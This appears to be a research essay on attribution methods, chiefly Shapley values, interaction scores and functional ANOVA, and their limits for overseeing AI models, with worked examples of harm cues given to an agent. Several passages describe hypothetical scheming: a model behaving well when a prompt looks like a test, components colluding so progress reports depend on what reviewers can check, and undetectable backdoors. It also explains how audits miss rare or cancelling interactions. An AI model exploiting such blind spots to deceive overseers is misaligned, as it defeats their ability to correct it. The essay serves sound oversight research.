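# Why oversight of model reasoning may require interaction-level attribution

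## Attribution, interactions and the oversight of model reasoning

Attribution is a family of techniques for working out which parts of an AI model, or of its input text, were responsible for a particular output. If a doctor gets a diagnosis from a language model, for example, attribution can indicate which symptoms in the notes influenced the diagnosis. Most common techniques give each part a single score, and a large score means that the output depended heavily on that part. But language models also respond to combinations of parts, and a combination can have an effect that none of its members has alone. The word "not", for example, has little effect without the word it negates. This extra effect is called an *interaction*. Some methods score interactions directly, but they usually require more computation. The choice of method matters for AI oversight because harmful reasoning may depend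 on a combination of considerations that look harmless individually.

### What an overseer wants to know

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model for worrying behaviour before release, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal activations, its memory, and training meant to make it honest. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, the report concludes that these sources of evidence will probably erode without intervention. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether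 it functions as intended. Good monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy, which may not show in any single action.

An overseer often cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone why it made a decision. Suppose a purchasing agent recommends a supplier. It may have done so because the supplier is the cheapest, or because a web page it read contained a hidden instruction to favour that supplier. The recommendation looks the same either way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the general point that understanding how a model reached a decision becomes important where people cannot easily supervise the decision directly.

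In the experiments of *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour. The chain of thought also may not reflect what caused the answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which researchers gave models a wrong hint and the models wrote elaborate, false justifications for it.

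An overseer wants to know which considerations led to an output and whether any of them was harmful. Attribution helps answer the first question by testing whether the output changes when something is removed and the model is run again. A person or some other system has to judge separately whether a consideration is harmful.

### Features, ablations and baselines

A *feature* here is any part that receives a score, though interpretability researchers often reserve the word for learned directions inside a network. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) score the words of a film review or the sentences of the articles in a prompt. Wei and colleagues' features include the sentences of a model's own chain of thought. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) covers the components of an agent's trajectory, the record of what came before the behaviour in question.

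Other features lie inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the model's activations, the lists of numbers passing between its layers, as a sum of a few learned directions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) studies how the effects of these directions combine. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does the same for attention heads, which carry information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another.

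*Ablation* means removing a feature, and the method depends on the kind of feature. Kang and colleagues replace a word with a mask token, Wei and colleagues delete a sentence, and Butler and colleagues set an attention head's output to zero. Ma and colleagues work with the 16 SAE features most active on a prompt. They subtract the contributions of the features they want to remove, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and then run the remaining layers.

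The *baseline* is what replaces a removed feature, and the choice of baseline can affect the score. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, distinguish a static baseline, such as a padding token or a vector of zeros, from one sampled from a distribution. A static baseline can produce input unlike anything in the training data. The model may behave erratically on such input, and the score then partly reflects how unusual the input is.

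Researchers also disagree about how to sample replacements for removed features. Suppose one removes "York" from "New York". A replacement sampled to fit the remaining words will often be "York" again, while one sampled without regard to them might be "banana". Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) favour the first method in *Explaining by Removing*, arguing that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues, whose argument Jumelet and Zuidema summarise, favour the second because they regard removal as an intervention, which should break the dependence between a feature and its neighbours. The second argument looks stronger for an overseer who wants to know what the model used rather than what the surrounding text implied, although sampling this way produces stranger inputs.

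An ablation experiment also needs a *value function*, v(S), which gives the model's output as a number when only the features in the set S remain. For a classifier, this can be the raw score of the predicted class. For generated text, researchers commonly use the log probability of the model's original answer, which falls as they remove features the answer relied on. They can also use a rating of how harmful the response is. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods can be described by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results, which determines whether the explanation preserves interactions.

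### The interaction formula

Suppose a prompt to an AI agent contains three cues. Cue A is a sentence saying that nobody reviews the logs, cue B gives the agent access to a payments account, and cue C urges haste. A classifier rates the harm in the agent's response. The score is 10 if A and B are both present, plus 2 if C is present. Three cues make eight possible subsets:

| Cues kept | Harm score v |
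|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

Write ∅ for the case where no cue remains. Adding A to the empty prompt changes the score by v(A) − v(∅), which is 0. That is A's *main effect* in its simplest form, the effect credited to A on its own. Adding A to a prompt that already contains B changes the score by v(AB) − v(B), which is 10. The difference between those two changes is the interaction of A and B:

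v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so it does not matter which cue comes first. A result of zero means the two effects add up, as they do for A and C (2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0). A negative result means the cues are redundant. If either A or B alone had been enough for the ten points, the formula would give 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10.

The number of features in an interaction is its *order*, so a pair has order two. For order three, the question is how much the interaction of A and B changes when C arrives. Writing that out gives

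v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

which here is 12 − 10 − 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 0 = 0. Cue C makes no difference to how A and B combine. The signs alternate with the size of the subset: plus for the whole group, minus for subsets one smaller, plus for subsets two smaller, and so on down. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, state the general version, in which a background set T of other features stays in place throughout. The interaction of a group S is then the sum, over every subset W of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|W|) · v(W ∪ T), where |S| is the number of features in S.

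In the example, the interaction of A and B is 10 whether or not C is present, but in a real model an interaction may shrink or change sign as the background changes. Any method therefore has to specify which backgrounds count and how much weight each gets. Functional ANOVA and the Shapley-Taylor index, two of the main methods for scoring groups, do this differently. A third, contextual decomposition, instead splits the model's activations at each layer into a part due to the chosen features and a remainder.

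### One score per feature

The simplest way to score features individually is leave-one-out, which removes one feature from the full input and records the drop in the score. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* includes this as a baseline, measuring how far the average log probability of the target behaviour falls when one component of the trajectory is removed. For the harm score, leave-one-out gives A 10 points, B 10 and C 2. These add up to 22, although the full prompt scores only 12, because leave-one-out counts the same ten points for both A and B.

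The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, avoids the double counting. The method adds the features one at a time in some order, credits each with the change it causes when added, and averages these credits over all orders. Three cues have six orders. A is added after B in three of them and is credited with 10 each time. It gets nothing in the other three, so its average is 5. B likewise gets 5, and C gets 2 because it adds 2 in every order. The scores now total 12, which equals v(ABC) − v(∅).

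Game theorists call that property efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues recount that it is one of four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The others require that interchangeable features get equal scores, that a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and that the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sums of their scores. This axiomatic basis helps explain why *TT-FSI* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for attribution. Computing them exactly for an arbitrary model requires a value for every subset of features. For 20 features, that means more than a million model passes (runs of the model on one input), so in practice people estimate Shapley values from samples.

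An overseer who saw only the scores 5, 5 and 2, without the table, could not tell that A and B matter only together, because a harm score in which A and B each added 5 regardless of the other would produce the same three numbers. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, so a reader of the scores would not learn that the double negative requires both words.

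### Faithfulness as prediction

An explanation can be tidy and wrong. *Faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model does, and a common test turns the explanation into a forecast: compute the scores from one set of ablations, then use them to predict v on ablations that played no part in computing them. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean)

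A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on always guessing the mean, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. Kang and colleagues compute this value over 10,000 random test masks for each input, and Butler and colleagues over 1,000.

Three cues give eight subsets, few enough to check by hand. Adding up the Shapley values of the cues present predicts the harm score correctly for four subsets and 5 points too high for the other four, which contain exactly one of A and B. The squared errors total 100 and the squared deviations from the mean of 3.5 total 158, so R² is 0.37. Lowering every prediction by 2.5 halves the squared error and raises R² to 0.68, the best that any set of single-cue scores can do here. Adding a term for the pair and refitting the single-cue scores raises R² to 1. Ma and colleagues report 1 − R² for the best single-feature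 fit, the share of variation it leaves unexplained, which would be 0.32 for the harm score. An R² of 0.68 would be considered a decent fit in many settings, but the single-cue scores behind it do not show the rule that produces most of the harm.

R² always depends on the choice of ablations. For an attribution to count as faithful, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires both agreement with the observed effects of interventions and validity, meaning that the model's training included inputs perturbed in that way. Without validity, a high R² on masked prompts may reflect how the model handles mask tokens more than how it handles prompts.

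Attribution scores that agree with the effects of one kind of intervention may not agree with those of another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, with the effects of steering, or pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction while it runs. Across 116 SAE features, SHAP's importance ranking correlated with the steering effects at only 0.26 to 0.28. The SHAP scores had no significant relationship with whether steering pushed the output up or down.

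### Explaining one output and predicting the next

Because every masked version of a prompt is still a version of that prompt, a high R² supports an explanation of an observed output but does not show how the model will behave on other inputs. Covert and colleagues draw the same distinction between local explanations, which cover one prediction, and global explanations, which cover behaviour across a dataset. The distinction also appears in work on written reasoning. Wei and colleagues explain a single chain of thought by asking how far each step depended on the ones before it, whereas other researchers have the model rewrite the reasoning many times and study the spread of results, which takes much more computation.

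Single-cue scores work fairly well for an investigator, who already has the harmful response and the prompt with all three cues. The scores point to A and B, and leave-one-out correctly implies that deleting either would have removed ten points of harm. An auditor, however, has to anticipate prompts that nobody has sent yet. If the auditor tested cue A in one prompt and cue B in another, each prompt would have a harm score of zero, but a prompt containing both cues would score 10.

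An explanation of one output can still suggest testable predictions. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". A later overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is one puzzle on one model, and replacing four words changes a prompt more than replacing two, but the interaction was a better guide than the SHAP scores to how the model would answer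 the reworded prompts.

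## What single-feature scores provably leave out

In the three-cue example, the harm score followed an AND rule. It rose by ten points only when cue A (nobody reviews the logs) and cue B (access to a payments account) were both present. Leaving cue C aside, a model could combine A and B in other ways. Under an OR rule, either cue adds the full ten points, and the other adds nothing more. Under an "exactly one" rule, either cue alone adds ten points, but the two together add none. This could happen if a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, and a prompt with both tempting opportunities looks like a test.

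### Three rules for two cues

The table shows scores for cues A and B in a prompt that contains both. Leave-one-out removes a cue from that prompt. The next column adds a cue to a prompt that has neither. The last row is a plain sum, in which each cue always adds five points.

| Rule | Harm with neither, A, B, both | Removing one cue (A, B) | Adding one cue to nothing (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) | Interaction |
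|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| OR | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | −10 |
| Exactly one | 0, 10, 10, 0 | −10, −10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −20 |
| Plain sum, 5A + 5B | 0, 5, 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 |

Removing cues one at a time reveals the AND rule but misses the OR rule. Under the OR rule, either cue alone keeps the harm at 10, so removing just one changes nothing and both cues score zero. An investigator who trusted those zeros would conclude that neither cue affected the response. Adding cues one at a time reveals the OR rule but misses the AND rule, because under that rule neither cue has an effect on its own.

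For two cues, a cue's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added alone and its effect when added to the other cue. Shapley values therefore flag both cues of an AND rule, but they don't show how the cues combine. The AND rule, the OR rule and the plain sum all give the cues scores of 5 and 5, yet deleting cue A removes all the harm under AND, half of it under the sum and none of it under OR.

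Under "exactly one", both Shapley values are zero, the same as for two cues that the model ignores. The harm score is also zero, so nothing looks wrong, even though deleting either cue would raise it to 10. Leave-one-out does better here because it gives each cue a score of −10, showing that harm rises when that cue is removed. But a cue that only suppresses harm, such as an instruction to follow company policy, can also score −10.

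The interaction differs across all four rules. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) illustrates a positive interaction with latitude and longitude, which give an exact position only together. More than one rule can produce a negative interaction. OR gives −10 because the cues are redundant, and "exactly one" gives −20 because the second cue cancels the first.

Researchers who study a model's internals run into the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on another prompt. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, much like removing a cue. Copying from the clean prompt into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore it, much like adding a cue. When researchers patch one part at a time, the first procedure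 finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and the second does the reverse. Redundant attention heads in real transformers can behave like OR gates.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a single transformer block and ablations that alter its weights. What patching restores and what ablation destroys generally depend on unrelated quantities, and neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough information to flip the output, patching in any one of them flips it, but ablating one may change nothing.

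Running both sweeps means removing each feature individually from the full input and adding each individually to the empty one. With three features, this covers all eight subsets and so recovers every interaction. With four features, it misses all six two-feature subsets, and with 20 it covers 42 of 1,048,576 subsets.

### Why the Shapley value loses the rule

The failure does not depend on having picked awkward rules. Suppose both cues together give 10, nothing gives 0, and either cue alone gives some number t. The Shapley value of A is then

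½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)] = ½ t + ½ (10 − t) = 5

and t cancels. AND has t = 0, the plain sum has t = 5 and OR has t = 10. A rule with t = 100, under which one cue alone is ten times as harmful as both together, also gets 5 and 5. The interaction is 10 − 2t, so it contains exactly the number that the Shapley values drop.

SHAP scores leave out more as the number of features grows. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that the scores for d features give d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown average outputs, one for each subset of features except the full input, whose output the user already knows. With 20 features, there are 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns. The scores alone cannot determine these averages, though knowing that the function is simple can make up for the missing equations.

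Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, treat the Shapley calculation as a projection and compute a residual for what the projection loses. A large residual means the additive summary should not be trusted. According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), the exact residual takes too much computation to be practical for a language model's outputs, so the paper estimates pairwise interactions instead.

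*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a limit for networks that build their own attributions into each prediction. If such a network assigns one contribution to each feature, and the features are correlated, its attributions must have at least a certain amount of prediction error on some polynomial functions. The computed lower bounds grow exponentially with the number of features, but they apply to the total error over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. The average error per subset, which would matter more to an overseer, could grow much more slowly.

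### When one score per feature is enough

None of this matters if the response is additive, meaning that each feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present. Removing a feature, adding it, and averaging its effect over all orders then give the same score, as in the last row of the table. Adding up the scores of the features in any subset also predicts the output for that subset.

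Single-feature scores are enough if the response is additive over the range that the auditor cares about. In the three-cue example, cue C adds two points of harm in every context, so its single score fully describes its effect. And if A and B are always present in a deployed system, perhaps because a fixed system prompt contains both, their interaction never varies and the auditor can treat it as a constant. The auditor would need to account for the interaction again if someone edited the system prompt.

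Whether the effects of two cues are additive also depends on the value function. Suppose the probability of a harmful response is 1% with neither cue, 2% with either one and 4% with both. The cues interact when their effects are measured in percentage points (4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1), but not in log probability, because each cue doubles the probability whether or not the other is present. Both descriptions are correct, but reporting that the cues "do not interact" would mislead a reader who is thinking in percentage points.

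Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simple transformers cannot represent a function that adds up one weight per token, apart from trivial cases. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, one per token. If a prompt repeats a single token, all the vectors are identical, so their average is the same whether the token appears once or five times. An additive function with a non-zero weight for that token would change with every repetition. In an example with film reviews, a simple linear classifier's score for two joined pieces of text was the sum of their separate scores, but this was not true of BERT, an early transformer.

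The proof omits positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, though the paper also tests practical models that have them. It rules out exact additivity over sequences of every length. This limits an auditor less than it may seem, because masking words keeps the prompt's length fixed and a good approximation may be enough. A model's response to one prompt could still be nearly additive, but it isn't safe to assume so without testing predictions on held-out ablations.

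Leemann and colleagues propose a compromise that gives each token two scores, a value for its independent effect and an importance that sets its weight relative to the other tokens. The scores capture one kind of interaction, which comes from tokens competing for attention, and their number grows only linearly with the length of the text.

### The impossibility theorems

The best-known negative results about feature attribution concern a different kind of information loss. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output over the baseline, a property called efficiency for Shapley values. A method is linear if a feature's score for a sum of functions is the sum of its scores for each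 function. For a model that sums one function per feature, each feature then gets the score of its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose someone uses the scores to judge whether a slight increase in a feature would raise the output, and answers yes or no. The sensitivity of this test is the chance of a yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the chance of a no when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and the two sum to 1 for any such guesser. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a sum above 1 across a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks are easily rich enough. The paper reaches similar conclusions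 about finding spurious features and about advising people how to change an input to get a different decision.

A one-feature example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the feature z ranges evenly from 0 to 1 over the baseline, and the input to explain has z = 0.5. Three models output 10z, 10(1 − z) and a constant 5. Each outputs 5 at z = 0.5 and averages 5 over the baseline, so completeness forces z's score to be 5 − 5 = 0 in all three. The scores are the same even though, as z increases near the input, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays flat.

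The trick also works for nonzero scores. If we lower all three outputs by 4 wherever z is below 0.25 or above 0.75, each average drops to 3 and each score becomes 2, but the behaviour near z = 0.5 doesn't change. We can therefore infer very little about the slope at a point from a score that compares that point with an average, because changes far away can offset almost any behaviour nearby.

The proposed remedy is to define the task first and then evaluate the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, to test whether the output rises with feature z, one can increase z and observe the output. This takes only a few evaluations for one feature, but it answers only that question.

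These worst-case theorems show that a rich class contains models on which the test fails, but not that any particular trained model is one of them. They also assume continuous inputs, whereas a sentence is either in the prompt or absent. A model's output has no slope with respect to such a feature, and the scores completely determine an additive function of such features. The theorems also don't cover the conditional form of SHAP, which samples replacements that fit the remaining features.

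The models used as counterexamples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* are additive, meaning they contain no interactions. Supplementing SHAP with a score for every pair of features would add only zeros and give the user no new information, so the theorems are not a reason to measure interactions. The case for interaction scores rests on examples like AND and OR, where the missing information is about how features combine.

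Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different test. They take all the functions that agree with the model's prediction on an input and check whether the explanation narrows them down to a set less able to fit random labels. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees. It passes for trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough.

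The reason is that the usual form of SHAP depends only on the overall average and on the model's outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the explained input. Deep trees can match on all of these values and still behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. Interaction scores computed from the same averages seem to have the same weakness. Günther and colleagues conclude that an auditor can deduce nothing tangible from such explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. That seems right for an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in general, but it is too harsh for an investigator who only wants to know what happens when one sentence is removed from one prompt, because a single ablation measures that directly.

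*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a more recent impossibility result with a similar name, addresses a different problem. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and include every feature all at once. This is a problem for claims about what models trained on a given dataset rely on, but less of a problem for an overseer examining one fixed model.

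### New interactions as a warning sign

The theorems do not establish whether interactions are especially connected with dangerous behaviour. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, argue that they might be. Part of their argument is that a list of single-feature scores implies a prediction for any combination of features, which is the sum of their scores. If you do not measure interactions, they write, you should "notice that you are assuming they are 0".

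MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to compare the change from ablating a set of features together with the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone. For ten attention heads, this takes 12 model passes. Removing both cues lowers the harm by 10 under either rule, but the single removals sum to 20 under AND and 0 under OR. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but doesn't show which features interact. Interactions can also cancel, as MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge, so a match doesn't rule them out. If a model contains one AND pair and one separate OR pair, each worth ten points, the joint ablation removes 20 points and the four single ablations also sum to 20.

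The safety argument concerns the change from training to deployment. Developers compute attributions on data that people have supervised thoroughly. In deployment, some features score slightly higher and others slightly lower, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. MacLeod and colleagues propose looking for interactions that were absent from the supervised data, because these would be a difference in kind, not just in degree. Their concern is deception and collusion, where parts of a model work together to mislead its overseers.

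Suppose one component tracks what reviewers can check and another drafts the model's progress reports. On supervised data, their effects add. If they begin to interact in deployment, the content of the reports has started to depend on what reviewers can check. Both components were active all along, so their individual scores might hardly change.

This is plausible, but new interactions can also be harmless. MacLeod and colleagues themselves describe a classifier that detects French. In a long French sentence, replacing any one word changes almost nothing, but replacing all of them changes the classifier's output, so the words interact strongly through redundancy. If the supervised data had contained only English text with an occasional French word, the first text written entirely in French would set off the alarm. Ordinary language constantly produces new combinations of words, so the signal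 would probably be more useful for a small set of internal components, whose normal interactions developers could catalogue, than for the tokens of a prompt.

Deception could also appear without any new interaction. A model might have a single internal direction that is active when nobody is checking and by itself makes the model's answers less honest. A per-feature score would detect this, and pair scores would add nothing. Whether an effect counts as an interaction also depends on how the auditor defines the features. Cues A and B interact when scored as two sentences, but if the auditor scores them as one feature, "unsupervised access to money", the whole ten points become that feature's main effect. And if the model was already deceptive on the supervised data and nobody noticed, the baseline includes that deception and the comparison shows no change.

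A new interaction is therefore a good reason to examine a case more closely, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. MacLeod and colleagues present anomaly detection as a promising future direction but report no experiment on it, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Interaction scores cannot guarantee safety either, however much attribution improves, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient audit.

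## Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (fANOVA) splits a model's output into a mean, a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. It weights each background, meaning the rest of the prompt, by how often it occurs under a probability distribution over inputs. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's 1925 analysis of variance, a method for separating the effects of two variables on an outcome. Wassily Hoeffding published the version for functions in 1948, and engineers now use it to find which inputs most affect a simulation's results.

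### The decomposition

Let F(X) be the model's output on a random input X, and write E for an average over the chosen distribution. The constant term is the mean, E[F]. The main effect of feature i is

f_i(x_i) = E[F | X_i = x_i] − E[F]

which is the average output when feature i has the value x_i, minus the overall average. The interaction of features i and j is

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[F | x_i, x_j] − E[F | x_i] − E[F | x_j] + E[F]

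For a larger group S, the term is the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · E[F | X_T = x_T]. The signs alternate as in the interaction formula for the three cues, but with averages in place of single outputs. All the terms add up to F exactly.

In the three-cue example, cues A and B together add 10 to the harm score, and cue C adds 2. Suppose each cue appears independently in half of all prompts. The mean score is then 3.5. Half of the prompts with A also contain B, so prompts with A average 6, and A's main effect is +2.5 when it is present. Prompts without A average 1, so its main effect is −2.5 when it is absent. B has the same main effects as A, and C's main effect is +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. Prompts with both A and B average 11, so their interaction is 11 − 6 − 6 + 3.5 = 2.5. For the prompt with all three cues, the terms add up to 3.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 +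 1 + 2.5 = 12.

The fANOVA interaction here is 2.5, while the earlier formula gave 10, because fANOVA measures departures from the average prompt instead of the empty one. When cues appear independently, the fANOVA term for a group of cues is their interaction averaged over backgrounds, multiplied by (1 − p) for each cue in the group that is present and by −p for each that is absent, where p is the cue's frequency. With both cues present, and each appearing in half of prompts, this gives 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5.

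### Splitting the variance

When the features are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own features. For example, when B is present, the A–B interaction is +2.5 with A and −2.5 without it. The product of any two different terms therefore also averages to zero. This property, called orthogonality, makes the variance of the output equal to the sum of the variances of the terms.

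For the harm score, A, B and their interaction each have a variance of 6.25 and C has a variance of 1, for a total of 19.75. The interaction's share is 6.25/19.75, or 32%, which is why the best single-cue prediction had an R² of 0.68. Ma and colleagues measure this interaction share for SAE features. Statisticians call these shares Sobol' indices. A's main effect has an index of 32%, but its total index, which includes every interaction that contains A, is 63%.

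Researchers can guarantee independence by constructing the prompts themselves. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts about a conference that runs from a date in one month to the same date in another, and had language models complete an equally long interval starting in a third month. For example, if the first interval runs from January to March, an interval starting in May ends in July. They varied the three months independently and applied fANOVA to the activations at the last token. The gap between the first two months depends on both, so no main effect can contain it. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, the gap appeared in the interaction of those two months in the middle layers. The answer appeared in the three-way interaction from about layer 18.

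Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model used these terms. Subtracting the interaction of the first two months at layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, as did subtracting the three-way interaction in later layers. Keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction in those later layers raised accuracy above the unmodified model's. The other two pairwise interactions were just as neatly organised by the gaps between months, but removing them changed almost nothing. So a clear interaction in the activations doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

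### Rare combinations

Now suppose A and B each appear in only 1% of prompts, still independently, while C appears in half. The rule that produces the harm has not changed. C's main effect still has a variance of 1, but the main effects of A and B have variances of about 0.0001 each, and their interaction has a variance of 0.0098. Main effects now explain 99% of the total variance and the interaction explains 1%.

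For a prompt with all three cues, the additive prediction gives a harm score of 2.2, but the true score is 12. The R² is still 0.99 because A and B occur together in only one prompt in 10,000, so an auditor who saw that R² might reasonably conclude that the cues act separately. A sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing none with both A and B, but a service that handles a million prompts a day would receive about 100 of them.

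Engineers who study rare failures have a similar problem. According to *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021), surrogates (fast approximations fitted to a slow simulation) typically don't capture the tails of the distribution, where the failures are.

One remedy is to use a value function that is 1 when the harm score is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. C then drops out, and the A–B interaction accounts for 98% of the variance. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives a similar example with the sum of three independent random inputs. The inputs don't interact in the sum itself, but they do interact in determining whether it crosses a threshold, and these interactions become stronger as crossing becomes very rare or nearly certain.

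*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) computes its sensitivity measures directly from a set of failures. The auditor has to find those failures first, but the measures then require almost no extra computation. In the harm example, every severe failure contains both A and B, which would stand out because each cue appears in only 1% of ordinary prompts.

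The auditor can also change the input distribution by putting each cue in half of the test prompts, which raises the interaction's share back to 32%. Deployment frequencies are right for estimating average harm but poor for showing what the cues can do together, because they give a rare combination almost no weight, even if it is severe. Choosing the input distribution is therefore a safety decision, and an R² reported without that distribution is weak evidence about the worst cases.

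An investigator who already has the harmful prompt is in a better position, because the interaction term on that prompt is 10 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 9.8, which is most of the score of 12. Each term in functional ANOVA has a value on every input, though these values still depend on the population used for the averages. *Finding Structure in Language Models* objects that ANOVA works at the level of a population and so cannot explain an interaction within an individual sample. This objection applies to the variance shares, but the terms do give a value for the interaction on a single prompt.

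### Correlated features

Words are not independent. For instance, a prompt that mentions payments is more likely to also mention accounts. If A tends to appear with B, the average output for prompts with A includes some of B's effect, and the formulas above no longer give orthogonal terms.

Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) developed the usual fix, a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality. It requires each interaction to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own features, so the interaction contains only what those subsets cannot explain.

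Suppose A and B each appear in half of all prompts, but now 90% of prompts contain both or neither. Under hierarchical orthogonality, the A–B interaction falls to 0.5 on prompts with both cues and is −4.5 on prompts with exactly one. The table compares the terms for the prompt with all three cues under the three distributions.

| Distribution of A and B | Mean | A | B | C | A–B interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
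|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each, independent | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 1% each, independent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.8 | 1% |
| 50% each, matching in 90% of prompts | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% |

In the last row, the variances no longer add up. The main effects of A and B each have a variance of 6.25, but together they account for 22.5. The extra 10 comes from the correlation between them, and there is no obvious way to assign it to one cue or the other.

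*Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) gives a continuous example, X₁ + X₁X₂, where both variables are normally distributed with variance 1 and have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, X₂ has no main effect. At any other ρ, it has the main effect ρ(X₂² − 1)/(1 + ρ²), which comes from the interaction. The variance left in the interaction is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), which falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.45 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9.

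This simplification is reasonable for Patinier and colleagues, who want to know which patients benefit from a treatment. If two variables nearly always move together, either one predicts most of what their product predicts. But an overseer may care more about the few inputs where the variables differ. In the last row of the table, an additive prediction is off by only 0.5 points on prompts with both cues or neither, but by 4.5 points on the 10% of prompts with exactly one.

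### Exact results and missing combinations

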